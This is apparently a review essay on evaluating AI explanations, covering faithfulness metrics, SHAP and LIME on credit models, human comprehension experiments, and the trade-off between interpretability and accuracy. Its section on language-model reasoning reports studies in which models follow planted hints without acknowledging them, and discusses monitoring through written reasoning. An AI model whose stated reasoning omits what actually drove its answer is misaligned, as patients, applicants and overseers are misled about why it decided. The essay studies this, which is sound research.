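Suppose a model estimates a 90% chance of pneumonia from a cloudy patch, a fever and a cough. One explanation attributes the estimate to the patch, and another attributes it to the fever.

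| Explanation | Estimate without that feature | Comprehensiveness | Estimate from that feature alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 85% | 5 | 80% | 10 |
| Fever | 80% | 10 | 20% | 70 |

Sufficiency ranks the patch higher because the patch nearly produces the estimate by itself. Comprehensiveness ranks the fever higher because the fever and cough together can make up for a missing patch. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of three widely used measures can disagree in this way.

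They conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. Whoever runs the test has to decide which inputs to compare, what counts as a good result, and how to combine the results, and should base those choices on the purpose of the explanation. They examine, for example, a procedure that an American bank proposed for selecting the reasons in refusal notices. The form of the notice and the rules about its content justify some of the bank's choices, but others rest on mathematical properties that nobody has connected to the purpose of the notice. Other researchers they cite are more pessimistic and doubt that such measures are reliable enough for real use.

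Deletion results are also hard to interpret because an X-ray with gray squares over part of the lung is unlike anything in the training data. If the output falls, the cause may be the missing lung tissue, or the model may behave erratically on unfamiliar images.

Retraining after removal avoids the problem of testing a model on altered cases that are unlike its training data. The researcher removes the highest-ranked features from every case, trains a new model on the altered data, and measures how much accuracy drops. But this tests a different model, which may recover the lost information from related features that the original model didn't use. The test also averages over the whole dataset, so it can't show whether one applicant's explanation was right.

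The test may not be very sensitive either. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) used it to compare five attribution methods on census income data and on 30,000 credit card accounts. Scores were typically about 0.4, and no two methods differed by more than 0.01. Katakam concludes that all five find comparably important features, but the scores would also be this close if the test could not tell good rankings from mediocre ones.

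Adebayo and colleagues introduced a cruder check in 2018. The researcher replaces the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with random ones and generates the explanation again. If a saliency map barely changes, it can't have depended on what the model learned, and may only trace the outlines in the image. Passing the test proves little, though, because a method that ranked the features in exactly the reverse of their true order would also pass.

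Explanations can be checked against known answers when the data is synthetic. Katakam created three datasets with 20 features each, of which only five or six affected the outcome and the rest were noise. He trained neural networks on them and measured how much of the attribution went to noise. On data with simple linear relationships, SHAP assigned 16% of the attribution to noise and LIME assigned 17%. On two datasets with curved or interacting relationships, the figures were 41% and 50% for SHAP, and 62% and 63% for LIME. Katakam's own method assigned the least to noise on all three datasets, with 7%, 24% and 40%.

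Katakam knows the formula that produced the data, but the explanation must be true of the network, which may have learned something else. On the curved and interacting data, the networks fit their training cases perfectly, including random errors he had added to the labels. They may therefore use some of the noise features, and attributing a prediction to those features would then be faithful.

Knowing the formula for a score doesn't determine each feature's correct share of it either. For these two datasets, Katakam calculates the reference shares by multiplying each feature's value by the slope of the true score with respect to that feature. For *f* = *a* × *b* at (2, 3), with values measured from (1, 1), this rule gives shares of 3 and 4, while the Shapley formula gives 2 and 3. Katakam's own method refines this rule, so using the rule as the standard may favor his method.

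All of these tests assume that nobody is trying to defeat them, but a model's owner can make its explanations misleading.

### Explanation tools on credit models

The most thorough test of explanation tools in lending is Blattner and colleagues' study for FinRegLab, an American nonprofit that researches financial technology. They trained models to predict default from the credit bureau records of credit card applicants. The simplest was a logistic regression, which turned a weighted sum of 44 features into a probability. The complex models were a neural network and an XGBoost model, which combines many small decision trees, and both used 652 features.

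The researchers sampled 3,000 applicants for whom the XGBoost model predicted a default risk above 10%, and treated them as refused. Nine tools, five from companies and four open-source, then listed the four features that contributed most to each refusal. Six tools were versions of SHAP and three were versions of LIME.

Nobody knew the true causes of the refusals, so Blattner and colleagues devised two indirect tests. In the neighbor test, they looked for another applicant who closely matched the refused one on the four features named in the explanation. If those features explain the refusal, the model should refuse the neighbor too. In the perturbation test, they improved the four features and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell. Both tests used four randomly chosen features as a comparison.

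| Source of the four features | Neighbors accepted, complex models | Change in predicted risk, complex models | Neighbors accepted, logistic regression | Change in predicted risk, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, ranked by harm to the applicant | 4% | −4 points | 9% | −7 points |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 18% | −12 points |
| Random choice | 33% | 0 points | 27% | +1 point |

On the complex models, the better SHAP tools clearly did better than chance, and LIME did little better than chance. Part of the difference came from how people used the tools. Two of the SHAP tools ranked features by the absolute size of their effect, which can put a feature that helped the applicant on a list of reasons for refusing her. These two did worse than the four that ranked features by how much they hurt the application. On the logistic regression, SHAP did better in the test with neighbors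 and LIME did better in the test with perturbations, the kind of reversal that Shanklin and colleagues describe.

Even good tools named different features. On the complex models, two of the better SHAP tools shared an average of only 1.8 of their four features, and two LIME tools shared 0.3. Much of this disagreement comes from near-duplicates, since one tool may pick payments 30 days late and another may pick payments 60 days late. After the researchers grouped features by what they describe, the overlap rose to 2.3 for the SHAP tools and 1.5 for the LIME tools. An applicant may not care about the remaining difference if both lists amount to "late payments", but a regulator comparing two lenders' methods might.

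The four features also explained only a small part of each refusal, so a short list can be accurate and still leave out most of the reasons. When the researchers improved the features named by the best tool, only 15% of refused applicants dropped below the 10% threshold. This is partly because many were far above it, and partly because four features out of 652 have little effect by themselves. In a separate task, companies tried to find each applicant a realistic way to qualify within a year. For the complex models, a few changes were often not enough unless they were implausibly large.

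The study's main limitation is that it can only rank tools against each other and against chance, so it can't establish that any tool found the most important features. The credit bureau also masked some feature names, so nobody could test how well the technical features translate into the sentences that applicants read.

### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Several models may be about equally accurate but give different predictions for some of the same people, which is called predictive multiplicity. Whether one of these people gets a loan may then depend only on which model the lender chose, and no explanation of the chosen model will show this.

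Models can also make the same decision for different reasons. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained five types of model, four built from decision trees and one logistic regression, on 24 datasets from fields including medicine and finance. Their average accuracy ranged from 79% to 83%, and all five gave the same yes-or-no prediction on about 68% of the test cases.

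The study then used SHAP to rank the features in the cases where all five models agreed. It compared the rankings of each pair of models by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the correlation was below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. In 77% of the comparisons, the two models differed on at least one of the top three features.

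On census data, XGBoost and the logistic regression made the same income predictions for 200 people. The explanations attributed XGBoost's predictions mainly to marital status, relationship and occupation, and the logistic regression's mainly to education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination could flag one model and pass the other.

Thackshanaramana traces the gap to interactions. A logistic regression can't represent a product like *a* × *b*, so it attributes the product's effect to *a*, *b* and whatever correlates with them. This is plausible, but several details suggest the size of the gap is uncertain. The models agreed only on the selected cases and only on the yes-or-no prediction, so their probabilities may have differed. The study also used one version of SHAP for trees and another for the logistic regression, which could have added to the differences. When the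 comparison was repeated with LIME on five datasets, the gap between the two kinds of pair shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. Thackshanaramana also found a perfect correlation between XGBoost models trained with different random seeds, and took this to rule out chance in training as the cause of the gap. But XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so changing the seed probably just produced the same model again. Neural networks retrained with different seeds had an average correlation of only 0.55.

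Each explanation may still be true of its own model. It would be a mistake, though, to treat the reasons for one model's output as facts about the world, for example by concluding that marital status determines a person's income. Blattner and colleagues similarly argue that when the aim is to explain why a particular lending model refused someone, there is no reason to expect another model's explanation to match.

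### Reasons that a language model writes

Language models can give reasons in ordinary sentences, and many write out step-by-step reasoning before they answer. The model produces these explanations in the same way as any other text, and they may leave out what determined the answer, even though they look like a record of how the model reached it.

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning reflects how it reached its answer by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a certain answer, such as a professor's opinion. They then look at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. If the reasoning doesn't mention the hint, it has left out something that affected the answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

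In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions. The share of cases in which a model mentioned the hint that swayed it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and differed more by model family and training method than by size. It also depended on the hint, and was about 54% for a professor's opinion and about 36% for the model's own earlier answer.

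Three ways of deciding whether a passage acknowledges a hint gave overall acknowledgment rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases, so the improvement on the 2025 figures may be partly due to different judges.

Many systems show the user only a final answer and hide the longer reasoning. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young compared the two in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint. Words related to the hint appeared in both texts in 32.4% of cases, in the hidden reasoning alone in 55.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B followed a hint 819 times and never mentioned one in its visible answer. The study searched for keywords such as "source" and "pattern", which can appear for other reasons and can miss a paraphrase, so the exact shares are rough. But the gap is large, and a doctor who reads only the visible answer could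 miss an influence that the hidden reasoning mentions.

Medical questions give similar results. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi et al., 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. The models answered 86–92% correctly. When the researchers added a hint stating that a wrong option was correct, the models chose that option 74–85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two almost never did.

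Researchers can also remove something that the reasoning cites and check whether the answer changes. Afolabi and colleagues blanked out the part of the question behind each reasoning step, one step at a time. This changed the answer for only about 10% of the steps. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested six other models on 150 questions by removing each clinical concept that a model had named as a key factor. The answer changed for 23.3% of the concepts. The rate was 21% when the original answer was right and 40% when it was wrong, which Bolla and colleagues interpret as a sign that models reach right answers through shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

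That interpretation is doubtful, because a clear case of pneumonia has several signs that point the same way, so a doctor who used all of them would keep the diagnosis after losing one. For the same reason, erasing the missed payments of the applicant with 450 points would not change her refusal, even though they lowered her score by 60 points. Wrong answers may also come from borderline questions, where almost any change to the text can change the model's answer. The models didn't always give the same answer when Bolla and colleagues repeated an unchanged question, so some of the 23.3% could be due to chance. Removal tests can therefore understate or overstate how faithful the reasons are. The planted hints are better evidence, because the researchers know that the hint changed the answer.

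*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the reasoning that models wrote when they gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. Two texts that led to opposite answers were 96% as similar to each other as two that led to the same answer, so most of the reasoning could apparently have supported either answer. Only GPT-4o's reasoning clearly changed along with its answer.

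Baker and colleagues, whom Young cites, argue that written reasoning can still help people notice dangerous behavior even if it is an imperfect record, because it only has to correlate with that behavior. A monitor that catches a problem in half of the cases is useful. Partial reliability doesn't help a patient or applicant in the same way, because she receives a single explanation and can't tell whether it is faithful.

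Tests of accuracy can't show whether an explanation is true of the model. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review, points out that a model's reasoning can be correct and complete without having caused its answer. The review found no clinical study that compares what a model writes with its internal activity. The medical evidence so far comes from changing the question and seeing how the answer changes, and it mostly concerns models from 2025 and early 2026 that newer ones have since replaced.

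## Do people understand the explanation?

A faithful explanation doesn't help someone who can't understand it. The computer scientist Donald Michie argued that a learning system should be judged by how well people understand its results as well as by its accuracy. In 1988 he set out three criteria. A system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it gets more data. The strong criterion also requires it to state what it has learned in symbols, such as written rules. The ultra-strong criterion further requires it to teach this to people so that they perform better than they would after studying the data alone.

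A neural network that scores loans meets only the weak criterion. A program that learned the lender's points score from past loans would also meet the strong one. The program would meet the ultra-strong criterion if loan officers who studied the points score judged new applicants better than officers who studied only the past loans.

Definitions of machine learning from the 1990s tended to keep accuracy and drop comprehensibility, because only accuracy was easy to measure. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues set out to make comprehensibility measurable too.

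### Comprehension as a test score

They modelled their definition on school reading tests, in which a child reads a passage and answers questions about it. They define the comprehensibility of a program *P* for a population *S*, written *C*(*S*, *P*), as the mean accuracy with which people from *S* use *P* to classify new cases after studying it briefly and without looking at it again. The new cases are a random sample of those the program covers.

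A program here is a set of logical rules, such as:

- X is *p* of Y if X is *p1* of some Z and Z is *p1* of Y.
- X is *p1* of Y if X is the father of Y.
- X is *p1* of Y if X is the mother of Y.

A learning system may invent a term to shorten its rules, but it can't give the term a meaningful name, so the reader has to work out what it stands for. For example, the system's rules might use the invented term *p1* for "parent" and *p* for "grandparent". If John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother, then John is *p* of Harry.

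"Brief study" is vague, so Muggleton and colleagues also define inspection time, the mean time people spend studying a program before applying it. They expected long inspection times to be a sign of confusion.

Their first experiment supported this. The participants were 78 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück who had all taken a course in Prolog, a programming language made of such rules. They studied programs for "grandfather", "grandparent", "great-grandparent" and "ancestor", each renamed *p* to hide its meaning, and answered seven questions about each. Those who took longer tended to score lower (correlation −0.38). The screen showed the program again beside the first question, so the test was easier than the definition requires.

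Students did better when the rules used the words "father" and "mother" than when they used the meaningless labels *q1* and *q2*. Those who worked out what *p* meant also answered more questions correctly, although answering the questions may have helped them work it out. Adding the invented term *p1* made little difference overall. It may have helped with "great-grandparent", where it shortened the rules most, but only among students who saw meaningless labels and had not yet tried to name the relation, and that result could be due to chance. The hardest program was "ancestor", which is short but refers to itself, and only 32 students named it correctly. The number of symbols in a program is therefore a poor predictor of how difficult people will find it.

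The second experiment tested the ultra-strong criterion. The researchers disguised the grandparent relation as a fictitious chemistry problem, and a learning system called Metagol found four rules that described it. Of 43 students, 22 first saw only the examples and tried to find the rules themselves. One succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.8 out of 7 on the test, and 5.2 on a second test after they had seen Metagol's rules. The students who received the rules straight away averaged 4.3, which was not significantly different from 5.2. If *E* is the set of examples and *M*(*E*) is the program the machine learned from them, the result is

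*C*(*S*, *M*(*E*)) > *C*(*S*, *E*).

The first score is suspiciously low, since guessing on the five yes-or-no questions should give 2.5 on average. Students could answer "don't know" in the first experiment. If they could here too, part of the improvement may come from students becoming more willing to answer, though guessing alone would not raise the average to 5.2.

Metagol's rules were correct, so students who learned them also learned the truth about the fictitious chemicals. When a model is faulty, understanding it doesn't necessarily make someone better at the task. For example, a credit-scoring model might mark people down for their postcode. A loan officer who understood it perfectly could predict all of its mistakes, but would judge applicants badly if she followed it.

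### Predicting what the model will do

In forward simulation, people predict what a model will output for new cases, usually after seeing some explanations. Researchers use the accuracy of these predictions to measure how well people understand the model.

Someone who guesses on 20 yes-or-no predictions gets 14 or more right about 6% of the time and 15 or more about 2% of the time. A person therefore needs 15 right to beat guessing at the usual 5% level. Even then, about four in a group of 200 guessers would get 15 or more right.

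This calculation assumes that the two outputs are equally common. If a loan scorer approves 16 of the 20 test applicants, someone who always answers "approve" gets 16 right without understanding the explanations. People can also use general knowledge, since most would guess that missed payments count against an applicant. A comparison group that sees no explanations helps separate what people learned from what they already knew.

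*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared a group that saw no explanation with groups that each saw one of three kinds. Participants estimated the AI's predictions. Only interval counterfactuals significantly improved both their understanding of the model and their trust in it. These explanations give a range of values that would have changed the decision, such as any income of 80,000 dollars or more, instead of a single value. They may have helped because a range gives more information about how the model behaves.

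In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether more faithful explanations lead to better understanding. They invented both the data and the AI so that participants couldn't rely on general knowledge. The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, saw wavy lines that the simulated AI sorted into two classes. Each line's class depended on one stretch, a peak for class A or a valley for class B. Random peaks and valleys of similar size hid this stretch, so participants needed the explanation, a colored highlight, to find it.

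For one group, the highlight covered the right stretch completely. For the other groups, the researchers shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it was in the right place. Participants practiced on 20 lines and saw the AI's answer after each one. They then predicted the AI's answer for 20 new lines without feedback and described in their own words how they thought the AI told the classes apart.

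| Share of highlight in the right place | Participants | Mean share of predictions right | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Scores were clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive because the data were consistent with anything from a fall of 14.8 percentage points to a rise of 1.7. Scores hardly fell further between 70% and 55%, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a further drop of 10 points or more. Nobody at those two levels got more than 15 right, and about two of the 98 people would be expected to reach 15 by guessing.

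These results suggest a threshold between 70% and 100% faithfulness, below which a more faithful explanation doesn't help the user. Nobody knows how faithful existing explanation methods are, because different measures give different values. A developer who improves a method's score therefore can't assume that users will understand the model any better.

Perfect explanations often failed too. In the 100% group, 23 people got at least 16 predictions right, but many of the other 28 stayed near chance. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the highlight, not the line underneath. The highlight showed people where to look, but they still had to discover that peaks and valleys mattered. Similarly, a saliency map on a chest X-ray can mark part of a lung without showing what about that part affected the output.

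Some people predicted well without being able to state the rule. Of the 23 high scorers who were given perfect explanations, 12 named the right pattern, nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern. In the 85% group, nine of the 17 people who named the right pattern still scored below 16. Some of them may have written "peaks" without fully understanding the rule.

The study was short and its task was artificial. It also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the badly placed highlights were useless or drew people away from the right part of the line. But the AI's rule was far simpler than those of most real models, which makes the number of people who missed it more worrying.

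### Felt and measured understanding

Asking people whether they understand is much easier than testing whether they do. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that adding AI-written explanations to charts about a model raised 128 participants' ratings of their own understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5. Such ratings can help show what people like, but the participants may not have understood any more than before.

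Psychologists had long known of the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. In 2021 Chromik and colleagues applied the idea to AI and argued that simplified explanations of single outputs lead people to overestimate how well they understand the whole model.

Baer and colleagues' results fit this. In the group with the worst explanations, almost nobody predicted better than chance, yet 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the group with perfect explanations, 59% agreed. People's ratings of their own understanding were weakly to moderately related to their scores when the explanations were perfect, and mostly unrelated otherwise. Even with perfect explanations, the ratings barely distinguished among people who scored below 16.

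*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note from the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reports the largest test in lending. In an online experiment, 8,860 UK adults imagined applying for credit and judged five decisions made with the help of an algorithm. Two decisions were right and three were wrongful refusals. One refusal used incorrect data, one relied too heavily on a single feature, and one ignored relevant features such as an income of £280,000. The table gives results for three of the experiment's four groups.

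| Result | Saw all the data available to the algorithm | Saw the features it used, with their importance and background data | Saw the same, plus the exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged decisions correctly overall | 82% | 78% | 75% |
| Challenged the refusal with incorrect data | 92% | 95% | 93% |
| Challenged the refusal based on one feature | 77% | 71% | 59% |
| Challenged the refusal that ignored relevant features | 51% | 36% | 31% |
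| Identified the most important feature | 67% | 83% | 85% |
| Felt confident about challenging wrong decisions | 72% | 76% | 76% |

People who saw more of the algorithm's logic were better at identifying its most important feature, but no better at identifying what role the algorithm played in the decision. They felt more confident but were worse at noticing when the logic was bad. Belton and colleagues suggest that these people checked whether the algorithm had followed its rule and thought less about whether the rule was sensible. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found in 2021 that showing people more information about a model could make its mistakes harder to detect.

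The last two refusals in the table counted as wrong only because they conflicted with the researchers' predictions of who would miss a payment. A participant who accepted them may have had a different view of what makes a good borrower. This doesn't explain the differences between the groups, though, because all the groups judged the same applicants.

People also read things into an explanation that it doesn't contain. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) tested this with 316 people and an AI that scored requests for a higher credit card limit. Some saw how much each feature had contributed to an applicant's score, and others saw curves showing how the score would change if one feature changed. Six of the ten questions could not be answered from the explanation provided, so the right response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

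When the explanation couldn't answer a question, participants who had only the feature contributions recognized this 28.7% of the time, and those who had only the curves did so 16.4% of the time. They did much better on questions that the explanation could answer, and those with the feature contributions got 67.6% right. In interviews, some people wrongly reasoned that if a feature had lowered the score, the applicant should increase that feature. A contribution compares the applicant with a reference and doesn't show what would happen if the feature changed.

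Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that pointed out when an explanation couldn't answer a question and supplied one that could. People who had practiced with it recognized 65.7% and 60.6% of the unanswerable questions in a later test without it. They also did better on the questions that had answers, so they weren't answering "cannot tell" to everything. But they didn't rate the explanations significantly easier to understand than other participants did, so a survey of opinions would have missed most of the improvement.

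People can also underrate their own understanding. Ngai, Bradbury and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction*, showed 15 people a tool that estimates the risk of type 2 diabetes. They compared nine participants' self-ratings with scores from interviews, and six understood more than they had thought. This is weak evidence, because the participants were acquaintances or relatives of the researchers, mostly with a background in science or technology, and the researchers assigned the scores themselves. Still, the interviews showed that one person didn't know that "T2D" stood for the disease, and another couldn't tell whether the risk was for the next ten years or a lifetime.

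### Whose understanding?

Muggleton and colleagues call a term public for a population if everyone in it already knows the term, and private otherwise. "Consolidation" (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) is public for radiologists and private for most patients. An explanation that uses the term could therefore score well with radiologists and badly with patients.

Most medical studies of AI explanations have tested professionals. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 studies in which people evaluated explanations from a working AI system. In 75 of them, participants had medical training. Only three of the 82 examined how people with the relevant health condition dealt with the explanations.

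This may partly reflect what patients want. In *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Care*, an interview study, patients disagreed about whether they needed to understand an AI's decisions, and some were content to rely on their physicians. But they expected physicians to know roughly how the systems work and be able to interpret the results. On that view, a hospital should test whether the radiologist understands why the chest-scan reader gave 83%, and whether the patient understands what the result means and what happens next.

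Recent tests with patients and the public mostly measure how well patients understand medical explanations, and the results are encouraging. In *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, 341 adults answered questions about a hospital discharge letter. The median score was 4 for a version written by GPT-4 and 2 for a conventional one. A randomized trial, *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, also found that simplified reports improved patients' understanding. In *Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations*, 54 people answered 98.1% of factual questions correctly after reading AI-written explanations of medical notes, although the questions may have been easy. *Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification*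 relied on self-reported understanding, which the paper lists as a limitation.

These studies show that AI can put medical information into words that patients understand, but they don't test whether patients can understand a model's reasons for its output. Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025) came closer to testing this in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*. They asked 4,302 people recruited online to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and explanations of the AI's predictions improved their performance. But people can do better at such a task by learning when to rely on the AI, without learning how it works.

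Radiologists can learn how a system behaves because they use it every day and often find out later whether it was right. The practice and feedback that Baer and colleagues gave their participants therefore reasonably imitate radiologists' situation. Radiologists' opinions of an explanation still can't replace a test of whether they understand it. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026), the 33 physicians surveyed rated a marked image with a written report as the most understandable format, but half of them trusted false diagnoses.

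A loan officer is in a similar position to the radiologist, except that feedback takes years and never comes for refused applicants. The applicant may see only one letter, with no practice at reading such explanations, and may not know the terms it uses. In another experiment by the FCA, people had a poor understanding of the annual percentage rate, the standard measure of what a loan costs per year, yet many relied on it to decide which product was cheaper. Less common terms from a credit model would probably confuse them more. Belton and colleagues and Xuan and colleagues tested members of the public who were imagining a credit decision. Their results may not apply to people who have just been refused a loan they needed, or to the officers who must explain the refusal.

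### Is prediction enough?

One objection to forward simulation is that a person can predict a model's outputs without understanding it. The nine people who predicted well but named the wrong pattern may have learned to match the highlighted shape to an answer without forming any idea of the AI's rule. But one written answer isn't enough to rule out that they knew the rule and couldn't put it into words, as often happens with skills learned by practice.

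Baer and colleagues accept that prediction is only part of understanding. They follow Speith and colleagues, who treat several abilities as evidence of understanding but none as a complete measure of it. This suggests testing several together, such as predicting outputs, stating the rule, recognizing what an explanation leaves open and noticing when the model is wrong. The results support this approach, since in at least one experiment for each ability, people had that ability but lacked another.

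A longer list of tests doesn't by itself show which abilities matter, or what to conclude about someone who passes half of them. These questions probably have no general answer, but they can be answered for a particular person with a particular job. A radiologist who can tell when an AI is likely to misread a chest scan has much of what she needs for the next scan, even if she can't say why the AI fails. An engineer who has to repair the AI needs to know why it fails.

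A refused applicant needs to know whether the lender used the right facts about her and what would change the result. Forward simulation, which tests whether people can predict the model's decisions, is a poor main test for her because she has little use for predicting decisions about strangers. A tester could put a false entry in her letter and see whether she finds it. In a study by Belton and colleagues, more than nine in ten participants passed a similar test whichever explanation they saw, but they had the correct record on the same screen.

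## Must one property be given up to gain another?

Many people believe that a simple model must predict worse than a complex one, and that an explanation must become less accurate as it becomes easier to follow. These claims are separate, because a model's accuracy depends on whether its predictions match what happens to patients and borrowers, and an explanation's accuracy depends on whether it matches the model. A lender could find that a simple points score predicts repayment as well as a neural network does, and still be unable to describe the neural network both briefly and completely.

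### Can a simple model be as accurate?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is mainly about tables whose columns have a natural meaning, such as income or blood pressure. She argues that when such data is well prepared, neural networks and large collections of decision trees often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules.

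Rudin's main example from lending is a 2018 contest held by FICO, an American credit-scoring company. Entrants had to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. She reports that interpretable models predicted just as well, and that an additive model from her own group won a prize. An additive model uses a separate curve to convert each feature to a number, then adds the numbers.

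Another example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, but on data from one Florida county, three rules about age, sex and earlier offenses were about as accurate. Rudin points out that long questionnaires also make typing errors more likely. If each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance of containing at least one error.

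Her explanation for such results starts from the fact that data are limited. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error rate is at most negligibly higher than that of the best model anyone can find. Very different kinds of model often perform about equally well on the same data, which suggests that this set is large and varied. If so, it probably includes at least one simple model, which would be both accurate and interpretable.

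Finding that model can take a lot of computation. One method searches for the model that minimizes

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules).

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least 1% of the cases.

The Rashomon argument makes it likely, but not certain, that an accurate simple model exists. Thousands of neural networks might classify chest X-rays equally well even if no short rule about pixels could match them. A simple model's reasons are also not the only possible ones. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) points out that several additive models can predict about equally well while their curves show different patterns. A lender that switches to an interpretable model can give each applicant that model's true reasons, but predictive multiplicity remains, so an equally good model might have approved an applicant this one rejected.

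### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes why the project rejected its most accurate models.

Those models were neural networks, and on one dataset their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers also tried a less accurate program that learned readable rules, and one of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The project's doctors considered asthma a serious danger but thought the pattern was probably real, according to the American Association for the Advancement of Science's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health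 Care*. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent these patients home instead of giving them the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

Tests on held-out patients could not have revealed this, because those patients had received the same care. A model that correctly rated asthma as dangerous would probably have scored slightly worse. External validation would also miss it at any hospital that treats asthma patients urgently.

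The researchers knew several ways to remove the asthma pattern from a neural network, such as leaving out the feature. They worried more about similar errors that nobody had found. For example, the network might have learned that pregnant women were at low risk, because they too had received urgent care. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single visible weight that a person could change.

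Caruana and colleagues later returned to the pneumonia data with an additive model that also includes some pairs of features. It computes

score = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ),

where β₀ is a constant and each *f* is a graph that a doctor can look at. The model had 56 graphs, one for each of 46 features and ten for pairs. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason.

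Doctors can delete such a graph or redraw it. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes an edit that gives patients with asthma an average risk. The edit is cautious because their true risk may be higher. The model in that study also predicted a lower risk for patients over 100, and doctors feared this would deprive those patients of care.

The asthma case is good evidence that readable models can reveal errors that accuracy tests miss. But the discovery also depended on doctors who knew that asthma is dangerous, and they might have overlooked an error that seemed medically plausible. Anyone with access to the neural network could also have found the problem by changing "asthma" from no to yes and seeing the predicted risk fall. They would have had to think of trying this, though, whereas an additive model displays all its effects at once.

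### Comparisons on tables

Additive models with pairwise terms have also done well on other health data. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, 2026) trained ten kinds of model on a US telephone survey of 442,067 people to identify those who had already had a heart attack. The table gives their AUCs alongside those of Caruana and colleagues.

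| Prediction | Logistic regression | Additive model with pairs | Best black box compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia | 0.8432 | 0.8576 | 0.8493 |
| Return to hospital within 30 days | 0.7523 | 0.7833 | 0.7835 |
| Past heart attack | 0.8405 | 0.8430 | 0.8440 |

The pneumonia row leaves out the neural networks from the 1990s. They beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, so they probably did about as well as the additive model.

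The second row shows that the measured loss in AUC depends heavily on which simple model people choose. Anyone who compared the black box only with logistic regression would conclude that interpretability lowers AUC by three points, but the additive model scores nearly as high as the black box.

The choice of features can affect performance more than the choice of model. Bin Tareaf and colleagues first included a diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan as features, although both may result from a heart attack. All ten models then had an AUC of about 0.89. Removing those two features lowered each model's AUC by about 0.05, while the best and worst models stayed within 0.005 of each other.

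They also tested whether editing an additive model could make it fairer. At the threshold they had chosen, the model's detection rate was 12.8 percentage points lower for women than for men. Deleting every term that involved sex reduced the gap only to 4.3 points, because other features carried much of the same information. A further adjustment for each sex reduced it to about one point. But setting separate thresholds for women and men worked about as well, including for a black box. The additive model made it easier to see where the gap came from, but wasn't necessary for closing it.

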